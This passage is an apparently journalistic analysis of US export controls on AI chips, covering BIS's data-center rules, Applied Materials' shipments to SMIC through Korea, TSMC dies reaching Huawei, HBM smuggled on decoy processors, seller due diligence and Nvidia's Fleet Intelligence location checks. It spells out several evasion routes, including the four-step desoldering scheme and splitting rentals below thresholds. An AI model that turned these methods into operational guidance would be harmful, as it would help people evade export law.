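BIS exempts data centers whose restricted customers use the chips only for a "commercial recommender system", if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS defines this as a tool designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. Online shops and social media companies depend on such tools. A system that generates new text or images does not qualify.

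The rule also requires a licence for any advanced chips sent to or within Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. It will judge applications partly by how well each country enforces its own export controls and how much it cooperates with American investigators.

Exports to these five countries need no licence if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but the exporter must file a monthly report listing the product, quantity, TPP, date, destination and parties to the sale. An American cloud company building in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centers, can therefore keep receiving chips while its Malaysian competitor waits for a licence decision. The American company must still obey the limits on Chinese tenants.

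### Where the rule can be evaded

A Chinese company that wants more than 757 H100s could rent smaller lots from many unrelated operators. Replacing Tencent's 15,000 B200s with lots of 333, just below the threshold, would take 46 separate data centers. Each would also need enough other customers to keep the Chinese share at or below half.

This could work for running finished models but would be much less useful for training. One site below the threshold could hold 47 copies of a trillion-parameter model, and the company could send each user's question to whichever site was free. The sites might also count as linked if the customer's software balances work between them. This is unclear, because BIS aimed its definition at shared infrastructure and the operators have no connection with each other.

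Hidden ownership is probably the greater weakness. A front company that buys servers has to account for them afterwards, which is why Company-1 allegedly needed thousands of replicas. If a front company rents servers instead, they stay in the data center and an inspector would find nothing missing. Investigators would have to trace the payments, or find out who logs in and from where. A customer can disguise its location by connecting through a computer in another country.

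The screening records depend on what customers tell the data center. BIS requires the checks to go beyond direct owners, to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". But ownership can remain in dispute even after a government has investigated it, as Megaspeed's has, and a small Malaysian operator is unlikely to be better than a government at establishing who owns a customer.

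Law firms also describe the restricted group differently. Katten and Morrison Foerster apply the headquarters test, while Jones Day includes companies owned or controlled by individuals or entities in China. The difference matters for a Singapore start-up whose majority owner is a Chinese citizen, because a person has no headquarters. The data center would have to record the owner, but it is debatable whether the start-up would count toward the threshold.

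The recommender exemption relies on the operator knowing what its tenant is doing. ByteDance, for example, runs some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develops language models, and both run on the same kinds of chip. An operator can see how much power the servers draw and how much data they move, but usually not which program is running. BIS will have the exporter's report, but the published summaries of the rule describe no requirement to inspect the tenant's work.

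The rule does not cover data centers inside the United States. Chips installed in Texas have not been exported, so a Chinese company can rent them without breaking the new controls. American providers hold most of the world's rentable capacity, by King's figures, and customers can train models from far away without much difficulty. Washington could supervise these rentals more easily than those in Malaysia, because the provider is within reach of American courts. But a Chinese customer currently faces less regulation when renting in the United States than in Malaysia. Congress could change this, and the AI Overwatch Act, a bill before it, includes a clause on remote access.

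### Industry's objections

Lawyers for the industry doubt that BIS has the authority to issue the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS itself supported Lawler's bill, apparently assuming that it needed new legal powers to control cloud services. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, studied American companies' data centers in China. Its *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* concludes that BIS could arguably regulate cloud computing sales that involve "US persons", but had no way to regulate those that did not.

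BIS answers that it regulates the use of a chip, and that the chip remains under American control wherever it goes. The rule calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to TechCrunch, as cited by The Vanguard USA. BIS already restricts exports for some uses, such as building missiles, so the argument is strong for chips that have yet to be shipped. It is weaker for data centers with existing Chinese tenants, where no chip moves and no use changes. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition the 90-day licence would lift. This may explain the warning of future export restrictions, since BIS can refuse later shipments without proving that the old ones broke the law.

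BIS's reading of the 2023 rule creates a more immediate problem because BIS wants companies that broke the one-half test to report themselves. An operator that built a data center for one Chinese tenant in 2024 would have to admit to a violation that BIS's advice gave it little reason to suspect, or stay silent and risk a larger penalty later. The words "for an entity" allow BIS's interpretation, but a court would probably ask why BIS waited three years to announce it while data center operators across Southeast Asia signed contracts.

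The threshold has also drawn complaints. WilmerHale calls it notably low, and by one measure it is. A developer that ran 757 H100s for 90 days at a third of their peak speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, around a tenth of the usual outside estimate for GPT-4. The limit therefore covers companies nowhere near the frontier. But a higher limit would make it easier to split an order among data centers. If BIS had kept the AI Diffusion Rule's figure of 26.9 million TPP, Tencent's order would need 21 data centers to stay under the limit instead of 46.

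Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told NPR's Jennifer Pak that the rule will raise costs for Chinese AI companies and slow their innovation, but leave Chinese chipmakers with the whole domestic market. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in the same report that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips and that domestic makers cannot keep up with demand, though this could change in 2027 (Pak, 2026, *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips*).

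If Triolo is right, the effect of a rule that cuts off rented capacity depends a good deal on timing. While Huawei and its rivals sell everything they can make, the rule hurts Chinese developers and brings the chipmakers few extra sales. Once supply catches up, it would push customers toward those chipmakers. Renting also gave Washington some leverage, because a provider that depends on Nvidia can cut off a tenant in a day. Washington will lose that leverage over developers who replace their rented servers with smuggled or Chinese ones.

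## Chipmaking machines, spare parts and memory

Chinese AI processors are the main substitute for rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, but they too depend on foreign goods that the United States controls. Huawei's Ascend processors consist mainly of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A packaging company mounts both on a common base. Chinese factories need foreign machines to make the dies, and they cannot yet make enough HBM.

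Chinese companies have found ways around the controls on machines, dies and memory. The evidence ranges from a signed admission to anonymous interviews.

| Goods | Route | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| Ion implanters, a type of chipmaking machine | From Applied Materials to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, through South Korea | Settled in February 2026; Applied Materials admitted the conduct |
| Finished logic dies | From the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to Huawei, on another Chinese firm's orders | US investigation of TSMC reported in April 2025; the firm, Sophgo, denies links to Huawei |
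| HBM | Into China on decoy processors | Reported in November 2026 from anonymous sources |
| Machines for factories that Huawei allegedly controls | Sales to companies that are not on the Entity List | Analysts' inference; often lawful for the seller |

### Machines sent through South Korea

SMIC is China's leading contract chipmaker and makes dies for Huawei. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 machines from the Californian company Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion. Applied Materials is a leading maker of ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity.

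On 25 September 2020 BIS told Applied Materials by letter that many of its products now needed a licence to go to SMIC. On 18 December it put SMIC and several subsidiaries on the Entity List, which extended the requirement to everything subject to the EAR. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026), which closed the case, describes what followed.

Applied Materials had expected restrictions since the spring and had designed what it called a "dual-build" process. When SMIC ordered an implanter, a factory in Gloucester, Massachusetts, built part of it and shipped the unfinished sections to a subsidiary in South Korea, with nearly all the parts needed to complete them. Workers at the subsidiary and a local contractor finished and tested the sections and sent them to China. SMIC's plant added an outer casing and a loading unit, which Applied Materials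 had always made in Asia and shipped from Singapore.

The day after the BIS letter, a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Between March 2021 and June 2022, the company used the plan to send SMIC the equipment for 54 implanters, worth about $118 million. For some models, one section was only stored in Korea, then shipped to China unchanged. The company's export software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but staff manually overrode the block when a shipment met the conditions on a checklist.

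The checklist applied customs law instead of the EAR. Customs officials use a test called "substantial transformation" to decide which country a product comes from, and the company's trade staff reasoned that enough hours of work in Korea would make the implanters Korean. The EAR have no such test, though they exempt many foreign-made products if controlled American parts make up 25% or less of the value. BIS concluded that this exemption did not apply because the implanters were not foreign-made. Production had started in Massachusetts to fill a particular SMIC order, and almost every part had come from there.

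*BIS Imposes Record Penalty on Applied Materials*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, criticises BIS for rejecting the customs test without replacing it with a clear standard. The objection is fair, because BIS relied on how few parts had gone to Korea from anywhere but the United States and did not say how many would have been enough. A toolmaker that bought parts in Asia and started assembly there might have stayed within the rules of 2020 to 2022. BIS narrowed that option in December 2024, when it extended its controls to more foreign-made machines bound for certain Chinese plants.

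BIS accepted that Applied Materials had misunderstood the rules, but that wording was negotiated as part of a settlement, and other facts in the order raise doubts about it. The company used the Korean process only for SMIC and kept supplying every other customer from Gloucester. It also feared losing more than $1 billion a year if SMIC switched to foreign competitors while BIS considered the licence applications. In its favour, the company filed more than 100 of those applications between 2020 and 2022, which a firm trying to hide its trade with SMIC would have been unlikely to do.

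BIS counted 56 violations, including two attempted shipments, and valued the goods at about $126 million. Applied Materials admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252.5 million. This is the legal maximum, twice the value of the goods, but only about a quarter of what the company had expected to lose in a single year without SMIC. BIS (2026) called the penalty its second-highest and said that the compliance staff and executives responsible no longer worked at the company. Applied Materials must also audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for two years. If it does not, BIS can bar it from exporting for three years.

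The settlement is civil and carries no criminal conviction. Applied Materials had also faced a criminal investigation, according to a Reuters report that TrendForce cites. When BIS announced the penalty, SMIC had already had the last of the 54 implanters for more than three and a half years.

### Sister plants, used machines and spare parts

The Applied Materials order also mentions that after December 2020 the company kept shipping products to SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List, and BIS did not punish those sales. A toolmaker can lawfully sell many machines to such affiliates, at least while BIS's rule on affiliates is suspended. The seller can check which company ordered a machine but is much less likely to find out whose chips it makes.

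Huawei may be using this gap on a large scale. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report, described a network of chip factories through which its analysts believe Huawei evades the restrictions. A later SemiAnalysis report, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), estimated that Huawei was the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2024, spending $7.3 billion, up from almost nothing in 2022. The spending figure depends on the analysts' inference about who owns these factories, because much of the equipment went to companies with other names.

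Machines from allied countries are another gap in the controls. Washington usually exempts Japanese and Dutch toolmakers from its equipment rules because their own governments have controls. Patel and colleagues report that Japan and the Netherlands often follow a new American rule six months later or not at all, and that Chinese factories order years' worth of machines in the meantime. Neither country had matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country. China could also still buy the NXT:1980, a Dutch machine that prints circuit patterns and can make the kind of dies Huawei uses. The Match Act, a bill before Congress, aims to align allied controls with American ones.

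Second-hand machines fall under the same American rules as new ones, so a Korean chipmaker that sells a used American implanter to SMIC needs a licence. But the sale may go through a dealer, and the machine's manufacturer may never learn of it. Trade in used implanters is ordinary, and Applied Materials' Korean subsidiary mainly refurbished them before it took on the SMIC work. There is much less public evidence about illegal sales of used machines than about the Applied Materials case.

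Spare parts and servicing matter because chipmaking machines run for decades and wear out. Many of the 180 machines that SMIC bought before 2021 are still working. The Entity List covers replacement parts as well as whole machines, so an American valve for one of SMIC's old machines needs a licence. Since October 2022, American companies and citizens have also needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, which can include repairing machines.

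Foreign parts and foreign engineers are harder for Washington to control. Patel and colleagues point to VAT Group, a Swiss supplier of vacuum equipment. Switzerland had no matching controls when they wrote. Parts like VAT's can keep old Western machines running, and Chinese toolmakers can use them in new machines. Huawei's toolmaker, SiCarrier, copies foreign designs and had recently raised $2.8 billion. In 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for controls on such components, but these would have little effect on suppliers in countries that did not adopt them.

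### Dies that TSMC made for another customer

Huawei also obtained dies from abroad. TSMC needs an American licence to make advanced processors for Huawei. In autumn 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die inside, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American and Taiwanese governments (Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions*). Sophgo denied any link to Huawei, and BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

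The design a contract chipmaker receives does not reveal who drew it or what the finished chip is for, so a customer can lie about both the user and the purpose. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that the order for Huawei's chips should still have raised an alarm. The die had tens of billions of transistors, which makes it very expensive to design, and the order came from a little-known company affiliated with a designer of bitcoin-mining hardware.

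Estimates of the number of dies range from two to three million. Government officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei now held all of them (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Patel and colleagues put the figure above 2.9 million. The teardown proves that TSMC dies reached Huawei, but no company or court has published the quantity.

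Huawei's more advanced processor, the 910C, uses two dies, so the TSMC dies would be enough for 1 million to 1.45 million 910Cs. That is roughly 0.8 million to 1.2 million H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggled AI chips through 2025. Estimates of China's supply probably count processors with these dies as Chinese-made, so evasion of the rules may account for a larger share of Chinese computing power than the smuggling figures suggest.

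Reuters, citing two unnamed people, reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more (The Japan Times (2025)). Seagate, a maker of hard disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over its sales to Huawei. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, so a $1 billion fine would require at least $500 million of sales, or about $170 per die if 2.9 million were sold. Press accounts from August 2026 mention no settlement.

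#### The rule on foundries

BIS responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which covers logic chips made with the 16/14-nanometre manufacturing generation or a newer one. A chipmaker or packaging company must presume that such a chip is a controlled AI processor unless it can show otherwise. Evidence that could overcome the presumption included proof that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or a declaration from a BIS-approved designer.

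The rule's status became uncertain four months later, when BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wrote that this left it unclear whether TSMC still had to check unapproved designers outside China. He said chipmakers had generally followed the rule anyway. He also called Sophgo a Huawei front company (Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*).

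BIS tightened the rule in November 2026. Designers from China and other countries of concern can no longer overcome the presumption by pointing to the chip's features. Either they need BIS's approval or authorisation, or their manufacturer needs a licence. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had paused several shipments to Chinese and other designers while it checked them. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* cites a *Financial Times* report that Samsung also halted some shipments to Chinese customers.

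This is a heavy burden for ordinary trade, since phones, televisions and cars also contain 16-nanometre chips. But a rule that relies on the customer's description would not have stopped the Sophgo order. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei was still using shell companies in 2025 to have TSMC make chips for its networking equipment and data-center servers, but they published no teardown to support this.

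### Why memory limits Huawei's output

A die is of little use for AI without fast memory. To produce each word of an answer, a processor must read the model's stored numbers from memory, and if the memory is slow, the die is idle most of the time. A 910C needs eight HBM stacks, which the packaging company must mount beside the dies. Slower memory is easier to get, but Patel and colleagues consider it unsuitable for serving leading models on a large scale.

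Patel and colleagues compared the two ingredients in September 2025. Their figures include the foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled, mostly lawfully, before the December 2024 controls took full effect.

| Supply | Quantity | 910C processors it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Dies from TSMC | 2.9 million | 1.45 million |
| Foreign HBM stockpile | 13 million stacks | 1.6 million |
| Potential Chinese dies in 2026 | over 10 million | over 5 million |
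| Chinese HBM in 2026 | about 2 million stacks | 250,000 to 300,000 |

The foreign stockpile was therefore about large enough for the TSMC dies, with little left for dies from SMIC. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025. After that, Huawei's output would depend on CXMT, China's main maker of memory chips, and the supply of dies could exceed the supply of HBM nearly twentyfold.

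These forecasts would change if CXMT produced more HBM. They fit later estimates fairly well. At 0.8 H100e each, 300,000 processors equal 240,000 H100e, which is within the Institute for Progress's range of 155,000 to 400,000 for Huawei's 2026 production.

Analysts disagree about how fast China will catch up. ChinaTalk's *Export Controls and HBM* put CXMT six to eight years behind the leading manufacturers, while Patel and colleagues thought it could produce HBM3E, a much newer type, in 2026. Huawei has also turned to its own memory for the Ascend 950, its main processor of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But it has told some customers that the next generation's Ascend 960DT, due in early 2027, will run largely on memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves. This suggests that Huawei's own memory is not enough.

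### Memory shipped on decoy processors

That account of Huawei's plans comes from The Information's *How Smugglers Get Expensive Memory Chips to China from South Korea*, which is also the source for the latest smuggling method. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, summarises the steps:

1. A smuggler runs a chip design firm whose processors are too weak for any data center to want. They give the firm a reason to order HBM.
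2. Packaging companies in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia mount Samsung and SK Hynix memory beside these processors.
3. The packages go to Hong Kong under the export code for processors, and couriers and commuters carry them into the mainland in luggage and car boots.
4. Workshops heat the packages until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp.

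The method exploits an exclusion in the December 2024 control. BIS requires a licence to send China separate HBM stacks above a certain speed for their size, but it excludes memory that shares a package with a processor and judges those packages by the processor's performance. A powerful processor would make the package a controlled AI chip, so the smuggler needs a weak one.

The exclusion probably doesn't protect him. It applies only "where the dominant function of the co-packaged integrated circuit is processing", as TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors* points out, and these packages are made to carry memory. Because Hong Kong counts as China under these rules, any violation happens before the couriers handle the package. But a customs officer who sees a processor with a low performance figure has no obvious reason to stop it.

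In April 2025, SemiAnalysis reported an earlier version in which CoAsia Electronics, a distributor of Samsung's HBM, supplied memory to Faraday Technology, a Taiwanese design firm. According to SemiAnalysis, Faraday had a packaging company mount the memory beside a cheap logic die and sent the result to China. Faraday denied breaking export rules or having ties to Huawei, and its president, Steve Wang, said that nobody could recover HBM by desoldering it. The Information's sources describe workshops that do this. Their account is plausible, since Shenzhen firms already repair memory faults on Nvidia's processors, but neither side has published test results. By September 2025, SemiAnalysis believed that the CoAsia and Faraday shipments had stopped.

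Nobody has published an estimate of how much HBM arrives this way. The Information called the extent unclear, and TechRadar notes that The Information's report gives no volumes, seizures or company names. SemiAnalysis's estimate of 13 million stacks allows a rough ceiling for the earlier shipments. Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, leaving about 1.6 million from all other suppliers and methods, enough for 200,000 910Cs. Some of those stacks were probably also bought lawfully.

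Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found Samsung and SK Hynix memory in several of Huawei's 910C processors. The memory was an older type, which is at least as consistent with stockpiling as with smuggling. Both manufacturers say they comply with export rules, and SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

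By May 2026, South Korean customs had found about $560 million of trade violations that year, more than in all of 2025, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). About a third of that amount involved strategic goods, including chips exported without a permit or under false declarations. The total does not separate HBM from other goods.

Prices indicate how scarce the memory is. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that the price of one HBM3E stack had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At that price, the eight stacks for one processor would cost about $32,000, more than the roughly $27,000 that Chinese buyers reportedly paid for a complete licensed H200. Brokers also sell memory from old Nvidia processors and surplus stock from manufacturers whose projects shrank or failed.

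## Checks by chipmakers, server makers and distributors

Samsung, SK Hynix, Nvidia and Supermicro all say they comply with export rules. Those statements can be true even while their products reach forbidden buyers, because under American law a company's liability for goods it sold to a permitted country depends mainly on what it knew. Washington therefore relies on companies to investigate their own customers. Fortune (2026) describes corporate compliance programs as the intended "cure-all" for a trade that is very hard to regulate.

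### What the law asks of a seller

Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, which is part of the EAR, a seller may rely on what a customer says about the user and destination of the goods unless something about the deal looks wrong. Such a red flag obliges the seller to ask questions, and it may ship if the answers explain the problem. If they don't and it ships anyway, BIS can argue that the seller knew the goods were going to a restricted buyer. Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted these passages in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), along with BIS's warning that deliberately ignoring bad information can lead to a heavier penalty.

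On 13 May 2025 BIS added advice for sellers of AI chips that listed eleven red flags and recommended checks on new customers and data centers, according to Mondaq. The red flags include a customer that gives no installation address and a data center that cannot confirm it has the infrastructure for the servers (Crowell & Moring). Reed Smith also lists sudden jumps in orders and the use of residential addresses. BIS also wants sellers to check when a customer was founded and who owns it (Digital Policy Alert).

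For data centers, BIS recommends a written statement that the site can run the servers and a visit by the seller or an independent auditor. According to A&O Shearman, it also wants sellers to evaluate whether a site has the infrastructure for more than 10 megawatts of such servers. A seller that skips the visit does not break a rule by doing so, but it will find it harder to claim later that it could not have known.

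The checks would have given mixed results in the cases described earlier. Hao Global has pleaded guilty. The claims about the other firms are allegations, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

| Check | Where it would have raised questions | Where it would have raised few |
|---|---|---|
| Founding date | Megaspeed, which began in 2023 and imported $4.6 billion of chips by late 2025 | Hao Global, which its owner founded in 2014 and left inactive for ten years |
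| Address | Hao Global, with its vacant office suite | Flying Tiger, which named a real data center in Taiwan |
| Jump in orders | Company-1 and Megaspeed in spring 2025 | The same weeks, when honest buyers were also rushing to beat the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Data-center infrastructure | Flying Tiger, which lacked the electricity and a lease | Company-1, which allegedly produced false leases |

A buyer's young age and fast growth are the hardest signs to interpret. Most companies that specialise in renting out AI chips are young, and many have grown very quickly, so a seller that refused all of them would lose much of the market. But under the guidance, a seller need only ask for an explanation, and a company whose growth is real can show where its machines are. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's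 diligence.

### Each company sees one customer

Sellers routinely screen a buyer's name against government lists and collect a signed end-user statement. Nvidia and Supermicro also visit some sites. These checks stop some smugglers. In one case, a Californian chipmaker could not verify the Thai company named in an order for 600 servers, and the sale collapsed. Nvidia told Bloomberg, referring to that scheme, that its diligence had led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers.

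The checks weaken further down the supply chain. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told senators in December 2026 that smuggled chips came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia normally knows which server maker received a chip. The server maker knows the machine's serial number and delivery address, the distributor knows which reseller paid, and the data center operator knows whether the machine arrived and how much power it draws. Comparing these records would expose many diversions, but no single company holds all of them. Distributors also have a commercial reason to hide their customers' identities from a manufacturer, which might sell to those customers directly.

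Nvidia can check further when it chooses to, as it did with its whitelist and site inspections for B300 servers. But prosecutors in the Keelung case say an Nvidia manager misled the inspectors, which he denies. Almost all the Nvidia and Supermicro staff whom prosecutors in Taiwan and New York have accused worked in sales, distribution or business development. Compliance departments rely on people in these jobs to explain who a customer is, so a salesperson who wants a deal to go through can influence what the department learns.

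Serial numbers help mainly after someone has found a machine in China, as with Gigabyte's rack in Shanghai. Warranty records could give an earlier warning. People in the repair trade expect an Nvidia chip to last two to five years before it needs repair, so a customer with 80,000 chips in steady use should eventually report 16,000 to 40,000 faults a year. It would be suspicious if that customer never reported any. Company-1 allegedly claimed that it was storing its servers, which would have explained a lack of reports.

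### Testing a customer's story against its electricity supply

A buyer would find it harder to fake a data center's electricity supply than its lease. The roughly 10,000 servers that Company-1 bought in the American Supermicro case would have needed about 100 megawatts before cooling if they all held H100s (about 10 kilowatts per server), or about 140 megawatts if they all held Blackwell chips (about 14 kilowatts per server).

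Cooling in a hot climate might add 30%, bringing the total to roughly 130 to 180 megawatts. Malaysia, which has a much larger data-center industry than Thailand, has about 1,400 megawatts nationwide.

Bloomberg's sources say Company-1 is OBON, which had announced a small data center in Bangkok. If they are right, OBON would have needed data center capacity equal to about a tenth of Malaysia's total to run what it bought. US authorities had not publicly accused OBON as of May 2026.

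A seller could have done this calculation long before the total reached 10,000. Sales of nearly $100 million in the quarter ending June 2024 equal about 400 servers at $250,000 each, which need 4 to 6 megawatts. BIS's 10-megawatt threshold corresponds to about 1,000 H100 servers or 700 Blackwell servers. The $510 million of servers that prosecutors say went to China in about three weeks in spring 2025 would have needed 20 to 28 megawatts, enough to fill more than two data centers of that size. BIS published its guidance on 13 May, towards the end of those three weeks.

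A buyer could fail the test for an innocent reason, since a supplier needs no data center for servers it resells. A person familiar with Siam AI, the Thai cloud company, told Bloomberg that OBON was one of several suppliers it had obtained servers from. But Company-1 allegedly presented itself to Supermicro as the end user, and an end user needs power to run the servers. If a buyer said it was reselling them, the seller should have asked for the next customer's name and checked that customer's electricity supply.

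The test is less conclusive for a buyer with several sites. Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That was enough power for about 39,000 to 55,000 chips if servers used all of it. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000, so most must have been at other sites, in storage or diverted. Nvidia would have had to check every site and warehouse to find out which.

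### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its Fleet Intelligence software in December 2025, at first as a way for customers to monitor their own chips, and released it generally in May 2026. The operator installs a small open-source program on each server, as TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes. The program reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, the software can also obtain cryptographic proof that a chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered. It does not offer this proof for the older generation that includes the H100 and H200.

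Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has developed a way to estimate a chip's location partly from how long messages take to reach it. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from Singapore needs at least 26 milliseconds for the round trip. A chip that replies in five milliseconds must be no more than 500 kilometres from Singapore. An operator can delay the reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so changing the timing alone cannot make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be near Singapore. Nvidia has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

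The software would have defeated the method that Company-1 allegedly used, because a replica server can't run a program or prove that it contains a genuine chip. But a real server still in its crate can't do so either. Huang told senators that machines often stay in boxes for weeks or months before a data center sets them up. A smuggler could use that delay, so the software will work better if customers must switch their chips on by a fixed date.

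In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use its Fleet Intelligence software if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November it announced that it would extend the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States. It gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it disclosed no penalty for refusing.

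The announcement leaves out several kinds of buyer in the known cases. Flying Tiger sold servers and did not rent out computing power, and Hao Global was an American company. Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. Most customers using the software presumably installed it by choice, and a company that plans to send its servers to China would not choose to install it. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. A customer can use it to prove a chip's location to BIS, but someone still has to ask for that proof. The software also cannot show who is renting a chip.

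Honest customers may still welcome Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes Richard Rudometkin, an executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. He called the new controls "another hurdle" for customers who had already passed background checks, but said his company would adopt the software if that helped them get approved for chips. Now that sales to five countries need a licence, buyers that can prove where their chips are should have an advantage.

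In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, said the location checks Congress was considering were new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the checks, says Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do them but never put that in writing, according to Infobae. Nvidia did not comment on his account. Before the association objected, Nvidia had told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could show which country a chip was in. The association may have meant that nobody had tested the method against operators trying to defeat it, which would be a fair concern, but Nvidia could have started with willing customers much earlier.

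### The Senate hearing of 3 December 2026

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee ten days after Nvidia's board reinstated him. Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* that he admitted computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and said it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That wording closely follows the legal test, which depends on the seller's knowledge.

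Warren pressed Huang on his public statements in 2025 that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. Her June letter cites a Bloomberg interview published on 20 November 2025, the day the Justice Department announced arrests over chips that had allegedly gone to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Huang replied that he had not lied, because he believed that Megaspeed had not diverted chips. His reply addressed only Megaspeed, although his earlier claim had covered every customer.

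His testimony about Megaspeed also fits poorly with Nvidia's earlier assurances. He said Nvidia had inspected the company's sites and got the impression that "they didn't want us to look at all the boxes". Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, then put Megaspeed on the "no sell" list in June 2025. Yet a few weeks before the hearing, Huang had said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware. Both statements could be true if Nvidia counted only the installed chips, or if it saw the remaining boxes later. In the first case, the count is weak evidence against diversion, because the doubt concerns chips nobody has seen running.

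Senators also asked Jensen Huang about his relationship with Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, who is not related to him. He testified that the relationship lasted from late 2024 until early 2026 and that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about it. He denied giving her confidential information and said he had not believed she was a spy. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports his claim that he learned of the "no sell" listing only later. If so, Nvidia's lawyers restricted one of its largest customers in Southeast Asia without his knowledge, while he had an undisclosed personal interest in that customer.

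It is also unclear who was in charge of export compliance at Nvidia. Lawmakers said Huang told a closed House session on 1 December that Teter was responsible, and that Teter told them the next day that he was not. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Nvidia probably had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). The lawmakers' accounts of the closed sessions are second-hand, but Nvidia's own announcement supports the concern. The company created the post of chief compliance officer only on 30 November and was still considering candidates. Its board has also set up a committee on national security and export controls.

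The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations. A person familiar with the matter told NPR that the company was cooperating and that investigators did not consider it a target. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that no company could stop smuggling alone. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

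### What a seller gains by asking

A seller that investigates a customer may lose the sale, and it may learn something that makes its past and future shipments look worse in court. If it asks little, it keeps the revenue and can say it did not know. BIS warns against "self-blinding" to remove that advantage, but prosecutors must still prove what the company avoided learning.

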